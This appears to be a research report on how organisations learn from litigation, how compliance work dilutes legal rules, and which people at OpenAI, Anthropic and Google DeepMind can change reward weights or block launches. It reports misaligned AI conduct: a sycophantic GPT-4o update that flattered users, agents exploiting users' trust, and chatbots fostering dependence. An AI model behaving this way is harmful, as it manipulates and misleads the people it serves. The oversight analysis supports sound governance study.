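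Acme once paid an outside firm to handle its claims. The head of risk management recalled that the firm's approach was "deny, deny, deny, fight, fight, fight". Acme brought the work in-house because that cost less. An outside firm paid to process claims has little reason to reduce their number, but after the change, claims were handled by people who knew the stores and could suggest improvements.

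Hospitals have a harder job because their patients are already ill, and it is often unclear whether treatment caused a bad outcome. A serious claim may involve millions of dollars, so hospitals build thick files of medical records, depositions and expert opinions. In 1983 the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a study of such files from closed cases. Thirty-five insurers provided the files, and volunteer anaesthetists completed a detailed form and a summary for each one. The collection had grown to more than 7,000 cases by the time Schlanger wrote.

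The project identified previously unknown causes of injury, and anaesthetists changed their practice in response. The death rate from anaesthesia fell from between one in 2,000 and one in 10,000 in the 1970s and 1980s to one in 200,000. Schlanger calls the project the great success story of American malpractice law. Better equipment probably also contributed to the fall in deaths.

Prison staff think about lawsuits constantly, though they almost never pay damages themselves. Schlanger suggests this is because they have to find records, prepare statements and give depositions. Prisons rarely use claims to work out how to prevent harm, but litigation has pushed them to keep logs, film the forcible removal of prisoners from cells, and write down their policies. Schlanger believes these practices make prisoners better off, since supervisors can check what officers do. But accreditation standards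 often require a written policy without specifying its content or checking whether anyone follows it, so a prison can comply without changing what its officers do.

Acme spends a smaller share of its money on claims than either prison system, yet it uses the information from claims more directly. Internal arrangements seem to matter more than the relative cost of claims in determining how much these organisations learn, though three kinds of organisation are too few to establish a general rule.

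### Police departments and hospitals

Joanna Schwartz, the law professor who described the General Motors case, became interested in the subject as a civil rights lawyer in New York. She told WKMS (2023) that when she questioned officers for a large case against the Department of Corrections, they had no idea how many times people had sued them. The city's lawyers shared information about the suits with each other, but it didn't reach the department.

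Schwartz's *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010) examined 26 law enforcement agencies across the United States and found that officials rarely had much useful information about suits over their officers' conduct, and that some departments systematically ignored it. In explaining deterrence, courts and scholars usually assume that officials weigh the cost of these suits against the cost of reform. Officials can't do that if they don't know which officers face suits or what the plaintiffs allege.

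Police have little financial reason to find out about the lawsuits against them. Governments pay about 99.98% of what plaintiffs recover in police misconduct cases, and in many places the money comes from general funds. Some departments pay from their own budgets, but Schwartz notes that a city may hesitate to let lawsuits cut too deeply into the money for fighting crime.

*What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) examines five police agencies that study the suits against them. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department found that two stations accounted for 60% of its settlement payments over six months, and investigated why. Another analysis found a cluster of head injuries involving night-shift officers at one station. After retraining and closer supervision, officers struck fewer people on the head and fewer people sued. These results show what a department can achieve, but they are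 weak evidence about typical departments because Schwartz chose the agencies for their unusual attention to lawsuits.

Hospitals pay more attention to lawsuits. For a 2013 study, Schwartz carried out 35 interviews and surveyed more than 400 hospital risk managers and patient safety staff. Fewer than 5% said they never or rarely used litigation data to improve safety. One hospital had noticed a cluster of pulmonary embolisms (blocked arteries in the lungs), and its risk manager called the resulting changes "hugely effective". The survey supports Schlanger's account of hospitals with a much larger sample, but respondents were judging their own work. In a survey by other researchers, most risk managers said their hospitals always told patients about errors, while hospital records showed that they sometimes didn't.

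There is also some evidence that being sued does little to change an individual doctor's habits. Schlanger cites a few studies in which doctors who had been sued were more likely to report changing their practice, but more studies found no significant difference. One suggested that doctors worry about malpractice collectively, whether or not they have been sued. The improvements at hospitals seem to depend on someone comparing many cases, which a doctor with only one case can't do.

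Claims are a poor sample of harm, even when a hospital collects many of them. In a 2002 national survey, 1.3% of the people who said police had used force against them improperly had filed a suit. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed hospital records and estimated that probably under 2% of negligent medical injuries lead to claims. Organisations that learn from suits generally combine them with complaints and internal reports, and give little weight to the size of the award. Suits are most useful for finding problems that those other sources miss. For instance, a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient may not find out until another operation years later.

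### What makes an organisation learn from claims

Schwartz proposes that an organisation studies its lawsuits only if it wants to improve, its leaders think suits contain useful information, and it has the staff and systems to analyse them. Some narrower explanations can be checked against her evidence and Schlanger's.

An organization can have the data it needs and still not analyze it. In a class action over violence by guards in New York City's jails, two experts for the plaintiffs read thousands of the Department of Corrections' own reports. They found that officers repeatedly used force in isolated areas, often hit prisoners in the face unnecessarily, and used force disproportionately against mentally ill prisoners. The department had never looked for such patterns. One jail marked incidents with pins on a map, but staff took the pins down each month without keeping the information.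 The department had the skill to do this kind of analysis, since it used it to track misconduct by prisoners, but nobody had the job of applying it to officers.

The person who studies the claims also needs a way to reach whoever can change the product or procedure. Acme's central office can instruct store managers. At a medical school that Schlanger describes, the risk management office reviews closed claims with the heads of clinical departments, who can then train their doctors. The equivalent for a manufacturer would be to discuss claims in design reviews, where engineers approve changes to a product. Investigators also need to hear about changes that engineers make. Those at General Motors would have solved the problem much sooner if they had known about the new switch.

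Organizations seem to learn more from lawsuits when the cost comes out of their own budgets. Acme pays all claims below $500,000 itself, and according to an industry survey 74% of hospitals insure their own doctors. But the prison systems Schlanger studied also pay damages without insurance, and they learn little from claims. Outside pressure can partly replace a financial motive. The Department of Justice has told most of the police agencies it investigated to study their lawsuits. Los Angeles County appointed a commission after a series of shootings and $32 million in payments over four years, and the independent observers the commission recommended began analyzing the lawsuits. A Jotwell review of Schwartz's later article *How Governments Pay* discusses the possibility that an insurer might apply similar pressure.

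None of this research randomly assigned organisations to different arrangements. Hospitals that care about safety may hire analysts and also have fewer accidents for other reasons. The case for an analyst with access to designers is still fairly strong, because in several examples we can trace a specific change to a claim or group of claims. The case for charging a department's budget is weaker, because it rests mainly on Acme and a comparison between hospitals and police forces, which differ in many other ways.

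### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer can correct a known fault much more easily than a carmaker can. General Motors had to recall cars from their owners, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days by restoring the old model on its own servers. Retraining a model takes longer but may still take only weeks, and the correction reaches every user of that model.

Frequent changes can also recreate the problem of the two switches that shared a part number. The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o's behavior but not its name, so two people who used GPT-4o a week apart could have been talking to different models. Anyone investigating a harmful conversation needs to know which version produced it and how that version differed from the previous one. If the developer has kept copies of both, an investigator can repeat Hood's comparison by giving each model the same conversation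 and comparing the answers, and doing this hundreds of times costs little, unlike repeating a crash test.

It would not show which training decision was responsible. OpenAI's update combined several changes. Fully separating the effects of three changes would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and ten changes would require 1,024. A developer would more likely remove the change it most suspected and see whether the behaviour went away, which could mislead it if several changes had caused the fault together.

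It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot's answer caused an injury. Schlanger describes causation in Acme's cases as "cartoonishly obvious", because a customer who slips on a wet floor has usually slipped because it was wet. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide may have been at risk already, much as a hospital patient was already ill. A court has to settle causation before it awards damages, but a developer can correct a dangerous answer to prevent further injuries without knowing whether it caused a particular death. Hospitals similarly learn from malpractice suits even when the doctor met the legal standard of care.

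Developers may have better records than police forces, which rely heavily on officers' own reports. If a developer has kept a conversation, it can read exactly what the model wrote. But it usually can't see what the person did after closing the app. A lawsuit can reveal this, which lets the developer identify one conversation among millions that looked unremarkable at the time.

The outcome of a lawsuit may arrive too late to be much use. The director of risk management at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston told Schlanger that litigation files were full of good information but too old to help a team that already investigated serious incidents thoroughly. The problem is worse for an AI developer that has replaced its model several times since the conversation that led to the lawsuit. An old case is still useful if the developer has carried over the reward signal behind it to the new model,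 which is another reason to record what changed between versions.

The dozens of suits against OpenAI are also too few for the kind of statistics that Acme uses, and too unrepresentative to show how often ChatGPT harms its tens of millions of weekly American users. Reading each case closely, as the anaesthesia project did, would suit them better. That project also benefited from pooling claims, since no single hospital would have had 7,000 to study. AI developers have no obvious way to pool theirs. The largest have little outside insurance, so there may be no insurer with files from several of them, and each company's lawyers have good reason to keep its files confidential.

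## What do compliance departments do to a legal rule before engineers see it?

In a large company, lawyers and compliance staff usually read a new law before any engineer does. They decide what it requires and give engineers something shorter, such as a policy, a checklist or a training course. Researchers have studied this step for decades, mostly in employment and privacy law, and disagree about whether it strengthens a legal rule or leaves it with little practical effect. The evidence from AI companies is newer, and nearly all of it comes from people who don't train frontier models.

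### Visible procedures

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned workplace discrimination in the United States but didn't tell employers how to prevent it. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argues that because such laws are broad and ambiguous, managers largely decide what they mean in daily practice. Over several decades, employers created antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Companies copied these from one another until they became standard, although many of the offices had no real authority over how managers treated people. This is called symbolic compliance, where policies and procedures signal obedience to a law without changing the conduct it targets.

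In Edelman's account, the procedures then change the law itself. Company lawyers assure their clients that the procedures protect them from liability, and cite the procedures in court. Judges come to see a policy or a complaints office as evidence that an employer is fair, and their decisions encourage other companies to adopt the same procedures. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law is meant to govern end up determining what it means.

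The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose a legislature requires developers to take reasonable care to avoid making users emotionally dependent. A developer's compliance department writes a policy on dependence, adds a yearly training module, and has each product team sign a form before launch. The company's lawyers could show all three to a court, but none of them changes the reward weights, so the next model encourages dependence as much as the last one did.

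*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred fair treatment from the mere existence of a procedure. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout, and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

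Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. One company's policy required employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the problem but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Plaintiffs won at least something in 43% of the cases. Each procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds of winning, which would lower a plaintiff's chance from 43% to about 20%. A procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate would lower it to about 19%. An unexamined procedure therefore helped the employer almost as much as an approved one, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many procedures as they examined and approved. By the end of the 1990s,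 about a third of opinions involved deference.

These figures show a correlation, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited the policy afterwards to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, partly because the association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs. They also point out that companies learn the same lesson either way, since anyone who reads the opinions will notice that employers with policies win.

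Some procedures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers promoted more women and minorities into management when they had concrete targets and someone held them to account, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to such a target is probably an evaluation with a pass mark, because people can check whether the model passed, though the developer can choose an easy test.

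Courts may come to treat AI developers as they treated employers. Many plaintiffs are bereaved families with far less money than the company, and a launch policy would be much easier for a judge to assess than reward weights. But a developer has to store its reward weights, while an employer's motives leave little evidence, so a plaintiff who obtains the weights through discovery could show that a policy changed nothing.

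### Privacy officers and engineers

Privacy law is a closer comparison, because software companies have to apply it when they design products. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) was much more hopeful than Edelman. They interviewed chief privacy officers named by their peers as industry leaders. These officers went beyond notices and consent forms and tried to avoid violating customers' expectations, even though American privacy law looked weak and fragmented on paper. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this to the Federal Trade Commission's new role as a privacy regulator, along with advocates, the press, market pressure and the growth of a privacy profession.

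They extended the research to Europe in their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015, reissued 2024). They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that they had spoken to privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain, and to engineers at the same firms. They found the strongest privacy management in the United States and Germany, where the rules were more ambiguous. French and Spanish companies had more detailed rules and leaned towards formal compliance.

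The law professor Ari Waldman studied whether the privacy officers' ideas reached the people who design products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed technologists and lawyers at American companies, from start-ups to leading technology firms, and observed some product development. Many of the engineers equated privacy with giving users notice or with encryption. Few remembered meeting a lawyer or privacy professional one-on-one to discuss their work, though some had attended short assemblies on security. Waldman concluded that products reflect the engineers' idea of privacy, whatever the chief privacy officer believes, because the engineers build them.

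Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, was more critical of the privacy profession. This time he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance services, and studied product demonstrations, webinars and industry literature. He found every stage of Edelman's process in privacy law. Compliance professionals often treated the law as a risk of lawsuits and investigations, and produced audits, training sessions and paper trails that gave consumers little protection. His later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), makes the case at greater length and describes how companies reduce privacy law to paperwork.

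Much of the conflict between these accounts comes from who took part in each study. A chief privacy officer can sincerely describe an ambitious policy that few engineers have heard of. Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview leaders, so their findings show what a capable officer can achieve but are weak evidence about the average company. Waldman's engineers may not be typical either, and he described his 2018 results as preliminary and partial. His article presents Bamberger and Mulligan's account as not yet fully realised rather than wrong.

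Edelman and Waldman think that vague laws let a company choose an interpretation that costs it little, while Bamberger and Mulligan think that vagueness can help a privacy officer argue for more than the minimum, since nobody knows exactly what will satisfy the regulator. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on what the regulator checks. A company has reason to heed its privacy officer's warnings if the regulator investigates actual products, but little reason to do more than write a policy if that is all the regulator asks to see. Waldman's research supports this, since he found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their designs.

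More precise rules don't necessarily help. Waldman found that clear privacy rules tended to specify procedures, so a company could use software to generate the necessary records. An AI law could go wrong in the same way if it set out a detailed duty to file a risk assessment, since a developer could satisfy it just by filing one. Under a vague duty of care, a court may instead look at the answers people actually got from the model.

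### Responsible AI in 161 studies

Companies often call their work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety "responsible AI". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of how people in industry do this work. The nine authors began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of them annotated the papers, and all nine helped sort the findings into themes. The studies relied heavily on what participants told researchers. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

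The review's search ended in August 2025, and only 21 of its papers date from that year. Most of the review therefore describes how companies worked before the present generation of models.

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception, because they knew about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar law in California. Later studies found much wider awareness. Some of the best evidence comes from the researcher Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people in the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

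Law seems to have contributed to this change, but often indirectly. European practitioners frequently mentioned EU rules, especially the GDPR. In the United States and Britain, many people first learned about responsible AI from public debate or a new company policy, so what they learned often came through their employer. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy came first. This fits the idea that practitioners pay most attention to problems that established laws cover.

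Fairness testing became more formal. In the earlier studies, it usually happened because an individual employee cared about it or because the company had suffered a public embarrassment. Some practitioners had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. In finance, health care and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies listed fairness testing as a requirement but rarely provided the staff or expertise to do it, which is almost exactly what Edelman means by symbolic compliance.

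From 2023, researchers found more specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and internal databases of user-reported failures. Some employers made good documentation one of their employees' performance targets. Such targets give employees a reason to do work they used to do voluntarily but, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, may draw effort away from fixing the problems that the documents describe.

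Expertise lagged behind awareness. More than 120 of the papers reported that even people responsible for this work often lacked the training to do it well. In one study, developers ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Chatbot teams had trouble assessing emotional manipulation or inappropriate tone with existing toolkits, partly because standard fairness tools suited systems that sort things into categories.

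Compliance staff and product managers in several studies felt unprepared to turn governance goals into something engineers could implement. Engineers struggled to explain test results to compliance staff. A legal rule can therefore lose its content even when nobody wants to evade it, if the lawyer can't design a test for it and the engineer doesn't know its purpose.

More than 120 papers also mentioned a lack of organisational support. Specialists often had to work within budgets and deadlines set by product teams, which left time only for superficial tests, and many feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. The number of papers doesn't show how severe the problem is at any particular company, and everyone who wrote the review has published studies of this kind. But the complaint appears throughout the period, even as companies created more specialist jobs, so hiring specialists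 evidently did not give them much control over the schedule.

Employees sometimes warned managers about regulatory risk to get money and time for responsible AI work, and this was particularly effective at companies with established legal and compliance departments. The expectation of regulation also led companies to write policies, create specialist jobs and set aside resources before anyone could enforce it. These findings are closer to Bamberger and Mulligan's account than to Waldman's, though a team that gets a budget by citing the law may still spend it on paperwork.

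Deng and colleagues worry that AI companies may already be repeating the pattern that Edelman and Waldman described. Deng and colleagues want rules that match the actual stages of AI development and require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. For example, a regulator might ask a developer to explain why it gave more weight to user approval. The developer couldn't answer with a general policy on user wellbeing. But the literature contains so few experiments that there is little direct evidence of how companies would respond to such a rule.

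### Developers at IBM

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. The developers build AI agents, which use tools and take several steps towards a goal with limited supervision. Each participant ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They then described the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, and the safeguards they had used.

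The table shows how many developers raised each of the main considerations. Each developer could raise several, and the counts don't measure how strongly anyone felt.

| Reason to give a risk priority | Developers | Obstacle to reducing risks | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would make the agent worse at its task | 14 | Extra engineering work | 22 |
| It would discourage people from using the agent | 13 | Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
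| It could cause serious failures after release | 12 | A less useful or accurate agent | 12 |
| It could break a regulation | 11 | Other business priorities | 10 |
| It mattered to clients or current business goals | 9 | Time pressure | 9 |

Fewer than a third of the developers mentioned regulatory compliance as a reason to address a risk. One participant, whose agent answered questions about credit card information, refused to tolerate invented answers because of the regulations that applied. Yet the same person called regulatory concerns "not really my concern" and thought the organisation should take responsibility when the agent's behaviour was not reproducible. This may be a reasonable division of labour, because the developer had an accuracy requirement to work on and didn't need to be an expert on the law behind it.

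It works less well when a legal duty has little to do with making the product useful. Another developer had put off addressing the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". An agent can exploit people's trust and still do its job well and attract users. For example, OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A developer who ranks risks by task quality and adoption would have little reason to prioritize this one.

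Many agents combine parts from several teams, which makes it harder to say who should fix a problem. One developer relied on another team's tool that had a security flaw. The other team didn't consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a way around it. Another participant had added a disclaimer about possible mistakes and called it "a crappy solution". Disclaimers are easy to add and to show to a regulator, so they could also appeal to a company that mainly wants to look compliant.

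IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents. The interviews therefore can't show what IBM's compliance staff did to any particular rule. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on reducing risks, so the participants were probably more aware of risks than the average developer. The three researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although they discussed their interpretation with colleagues from outside the company.

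### The people these studies leave out

This research offers little evidence about the people who set training objectives for frontier models. The IBM developers built products around foundation models, and some curated data for fine-tuning, but Lee and colleagues don't describe any who chose the rewards for a frontier model. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and a survey of 86, but it too covers people who reuse existing models. These developers knew a lot about possible failures but often took too few precautions when choosing a model, and they lacked concrete guidance from policymakers. Deng and colleagues found that most of the 161 studies they reviewed dealt with older kinds of machine learning. They call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and for more attention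 to lawyers, compliance officers and executives.

As a result, these studies can't tell us how often a legal duty reaches a post-training team, or what a compliance department removes along the way. Lawyers and engineers at frontier developers probably have trouble translating for each other too, since that difficulty doesn't depend on the type of model. Responsibility may work differently. A developer who builds on someone else's model can restrict its tools or add a filter, and can plausibly blame the supplier for the rest. The researchers who train the model have no supplier to blame, and they can change its behaviour directly. A lawyer at a frontier developer may also need to persuade only a small group to change a reward, while a company like IBM has to reach developers in dozens of product teams.

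## Who inside an AI developer can change a reward or stop a launch?

A lawyer who wants to change how a chatbot behaves has to find someone with the authority to change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks that set out who can hold back a dangerous model, but none specifies who can change a reward weight. Company law and most research on corporate governance also cover launches more than rewards.

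### OpenAI

At OpenAI, decisions about the most dangerous models start with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects its advice. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group can recommend a release, further evaluation or stronger protections, though it can't impose any of them.

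OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. It became an independent committee of the board in September 2024. *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, who runs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, as its chair. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

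In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the change because a charity controlled the business. They consented partly because OpenAI made commitments about the committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but attends the business's board meetings only as an observer. When the business's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

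Few board committees have such a strong formal veto. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) doubts that it constrains the directors more than the old structure did in 2023. In November of that year, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after staff and investors revolted. A committee that expected a similar revolt might ask for a short delay even if it wanted to stop the launch. The two boards also shared most of their members at the time of the restructuring. OpenAI promised only that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on both.

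### Anthropic

At Anthropic, two people decide whether a launch can go ahead. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether planned releases and development can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

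The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when Anthropic admits that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models pose that risk anyway. An extra check makes sense here, since a company under competitive pressure could use that argument to justify almost any release. But the chief executive and the officer have the final say on the report's contents in every other case, so they have a lot of influence over whether it relies on the argument.

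Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several other jobs, including reviewing major contracts, making sure the policy has enough resources, and receiving reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy. An officer who approved a launch could therefore receive a complaint about that launch. To reduce this conflict, Anthropic lets staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and sends complaints about the officer's conduct to at least one director.

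The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. After Anthropic's planned share sale, the directors the trustees elect will make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But those directors may not have a majority of votes if one of their seats is vacant. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven seats in October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties.

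The filing also gives the founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though not in elections for the trust's directors. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

According to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy changes, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and it has to approve the reviewers. Reviewers see a nearly complete version and can criticise the company's reasoning, sometimes in public, but they can't block a model.

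According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version promises a delay mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. The company can still pause voluntarily, and in late November it put the release of its next model on hold (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is good evidence that executives can stop a launch without a rule that forces them to, but weaker evidence about anyone else's power, because the chief executive already had the authority to decide.

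### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, for instance in cyberattacks, and a "corporate governance body" has to approve the plan. Google's examples of such bodies are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the model reaches that level, general release has to wait until the appropriate body accepts a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough.

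Google has since revised the framework, so the councils' names and duties may have changed. The 2025 version did not specify which council would prevail if they disagreed, or give a role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on a dangerous model? | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case |
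| Who decides? | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance council |
| Who else can block it? | Safety and Security Committee | Board and trust, if the case rests on competitors' risks | Not stated |
| Who informs the board? | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated |
| Who sets reward weights? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

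### Why a launch veto gives little control over rewards

A committee that reviews a launch has to judge a finished model as a whole. Suppose its members think the user approval signal should have had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Nobody has trained a model with the lower weight, so they must either accept a model that flatters users or wait for another round of training, which also delays every improvement in the update. The more improvements a company puts into one release, the more it loses by vetoing the release over a single fault.

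A researcher can easily change a reward's weight before training. Post-training teams generally try many combinations of rewards and put forward the candidate that tests best, so they have rejected most of the alternatives before a committee meets. The committee may never learn that a candidate that flattered users less tested almost as well.

The frameworks also leave out most of the harms behind the current lawsuits. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, covers severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It includes "harmful manipulation", but its examples are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release is often more suitable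 than testing beforehand. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it could go through this process without anyone discussing dependence. When OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025, the disagreement was about a model's manner, which these thresholds don't measure.

Lawyers have a formal role in the OpenAI framework. The general counsel and the chief compliance officer can propose changes to it, as can the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety, preparedness and information security, and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. These roles don't give lawyers a say over rewards. Meta's lawyers came somewhat closer to having one when they approved rules for what its chatbots could say, but such rules change a model only if they influence its training.

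Anthropic's plans for models that can automate AI research come closest to oversight of rewards. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for several kinds of problems, including training that conflicts with Claude's constitution. This could find a bad reward weeks before a launch review, but Anthropic does not say who would have to act on the finding. A reviewer could show that a reward for flattery conflicts with the constitution, but would struggle to show that a legitimate reward for user satisfaction has too much weight, because the constitution contains no numbers.

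A launch veto can still influence rewards indirectly. If a training team knows that a model will fail review above a certain rate of flattery, it has good reason to choose reward weights that keep the rate down. For this to work, the reviewers have to write the test before training begins, and the team has to believe they will enforce it.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk under the "three lines of defence" model. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) suggests how AI developers could use it. The managers whose work creates a risk form the first line and are responsible for controlling it. At an AI developer, they would include the heads of research and product. Specialists in risk and compliance form the second line, which advises those managers and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors form the third.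 They check whether everyone else's controls work, and report to the board so that executives can't easily suppress bad news.

Under this model, whoever leads post-training would be responsible for the harm a reward might cause, and could not leave it to the safety team. This division of responsibility is harder to apply to safety teams, because they may write some of the rewards as well as test the result. If a team trains a model to respond well to people in distress and also designs the test of those responses, someone outside the team needs to challenge the test.

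Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) argues for auditors in more detail. They could find risk controls that don't work, give the board more accurate information than executives do, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

An auditor could check a company's control over its rewards without knowing the right weight for each one. The auditor could pick ten recent updates and ask who had set the main weights, who had reviewed them, and which evaluations covered the behaviour they affected. If nobody could answer for three of the updates, the board would learn that the company had no reliable control over its rewards, even if all ten models behaved well. In Joanna Schwartz's and Margo Schlanger's research, most of the organisations that learned from lawsuits had likewise given someone the job of looking for problems.

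Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, executives can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on how good the individual auditors are. His case rests mainly on practice in other industries, and banks with all three lines have still failed badly. Auditors can also easily end up checking only paperwork. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. A company could pass such a review while training a model on a reward that harms people, as long as its policy didn't require anyone to look at rewards.

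### Directors' duties in Delaware

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe the company. A line of cases named after Caremark, a health care company, requires directors to try to learn whether the company is breaking the law. Caremark had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to such problems.

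*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) set the modern test. Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement, so most of these suits fail early.

Courts have been more receptive to shareholder suits against directors when the danger was central to the business. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people from contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over how they oversaw aircraft safety before and after two 737 MAX crashes. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

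An AI developer's board would have trouble arguing that safety is a side issue, but all three companies can point to committees or reports that deal with it. Their directors face a greater risk from ignoring warnings. If OpenAI's board heard about the repeated losses of control over its agents that California alleges, and did nothing, shareholders would have part of what they need for a claim. If the board never heard about them, shareholders would question whether the reporting system worked.

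These cases do much more to inform the board than to impose costs on a training team. A board can meet its duty by receiving a quarterly report on harmful conversations, even if nobody who sets rewards reads it. Any damages go to the company rather than the people its product hurt, and directors usually have insurance. The duty mainly concerns violations of law, so directors have more freedom over a lawful product that is bad for people. New safety statutes will narrow that freedom by making more failures illegal.

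In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers owe a duty similar to the board's within their own areas. An officer in charge of research who saw serious signs of illegal harm might have to report them upwards or act on them. A researcher who sets a reward weight is not normally an officer and so does not owe this duty.

### European rules on who is responsible

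The EU comes closer to naming the people who set rewards. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet their obligations under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities, which closely resemble Schuett's three lines with the board added.

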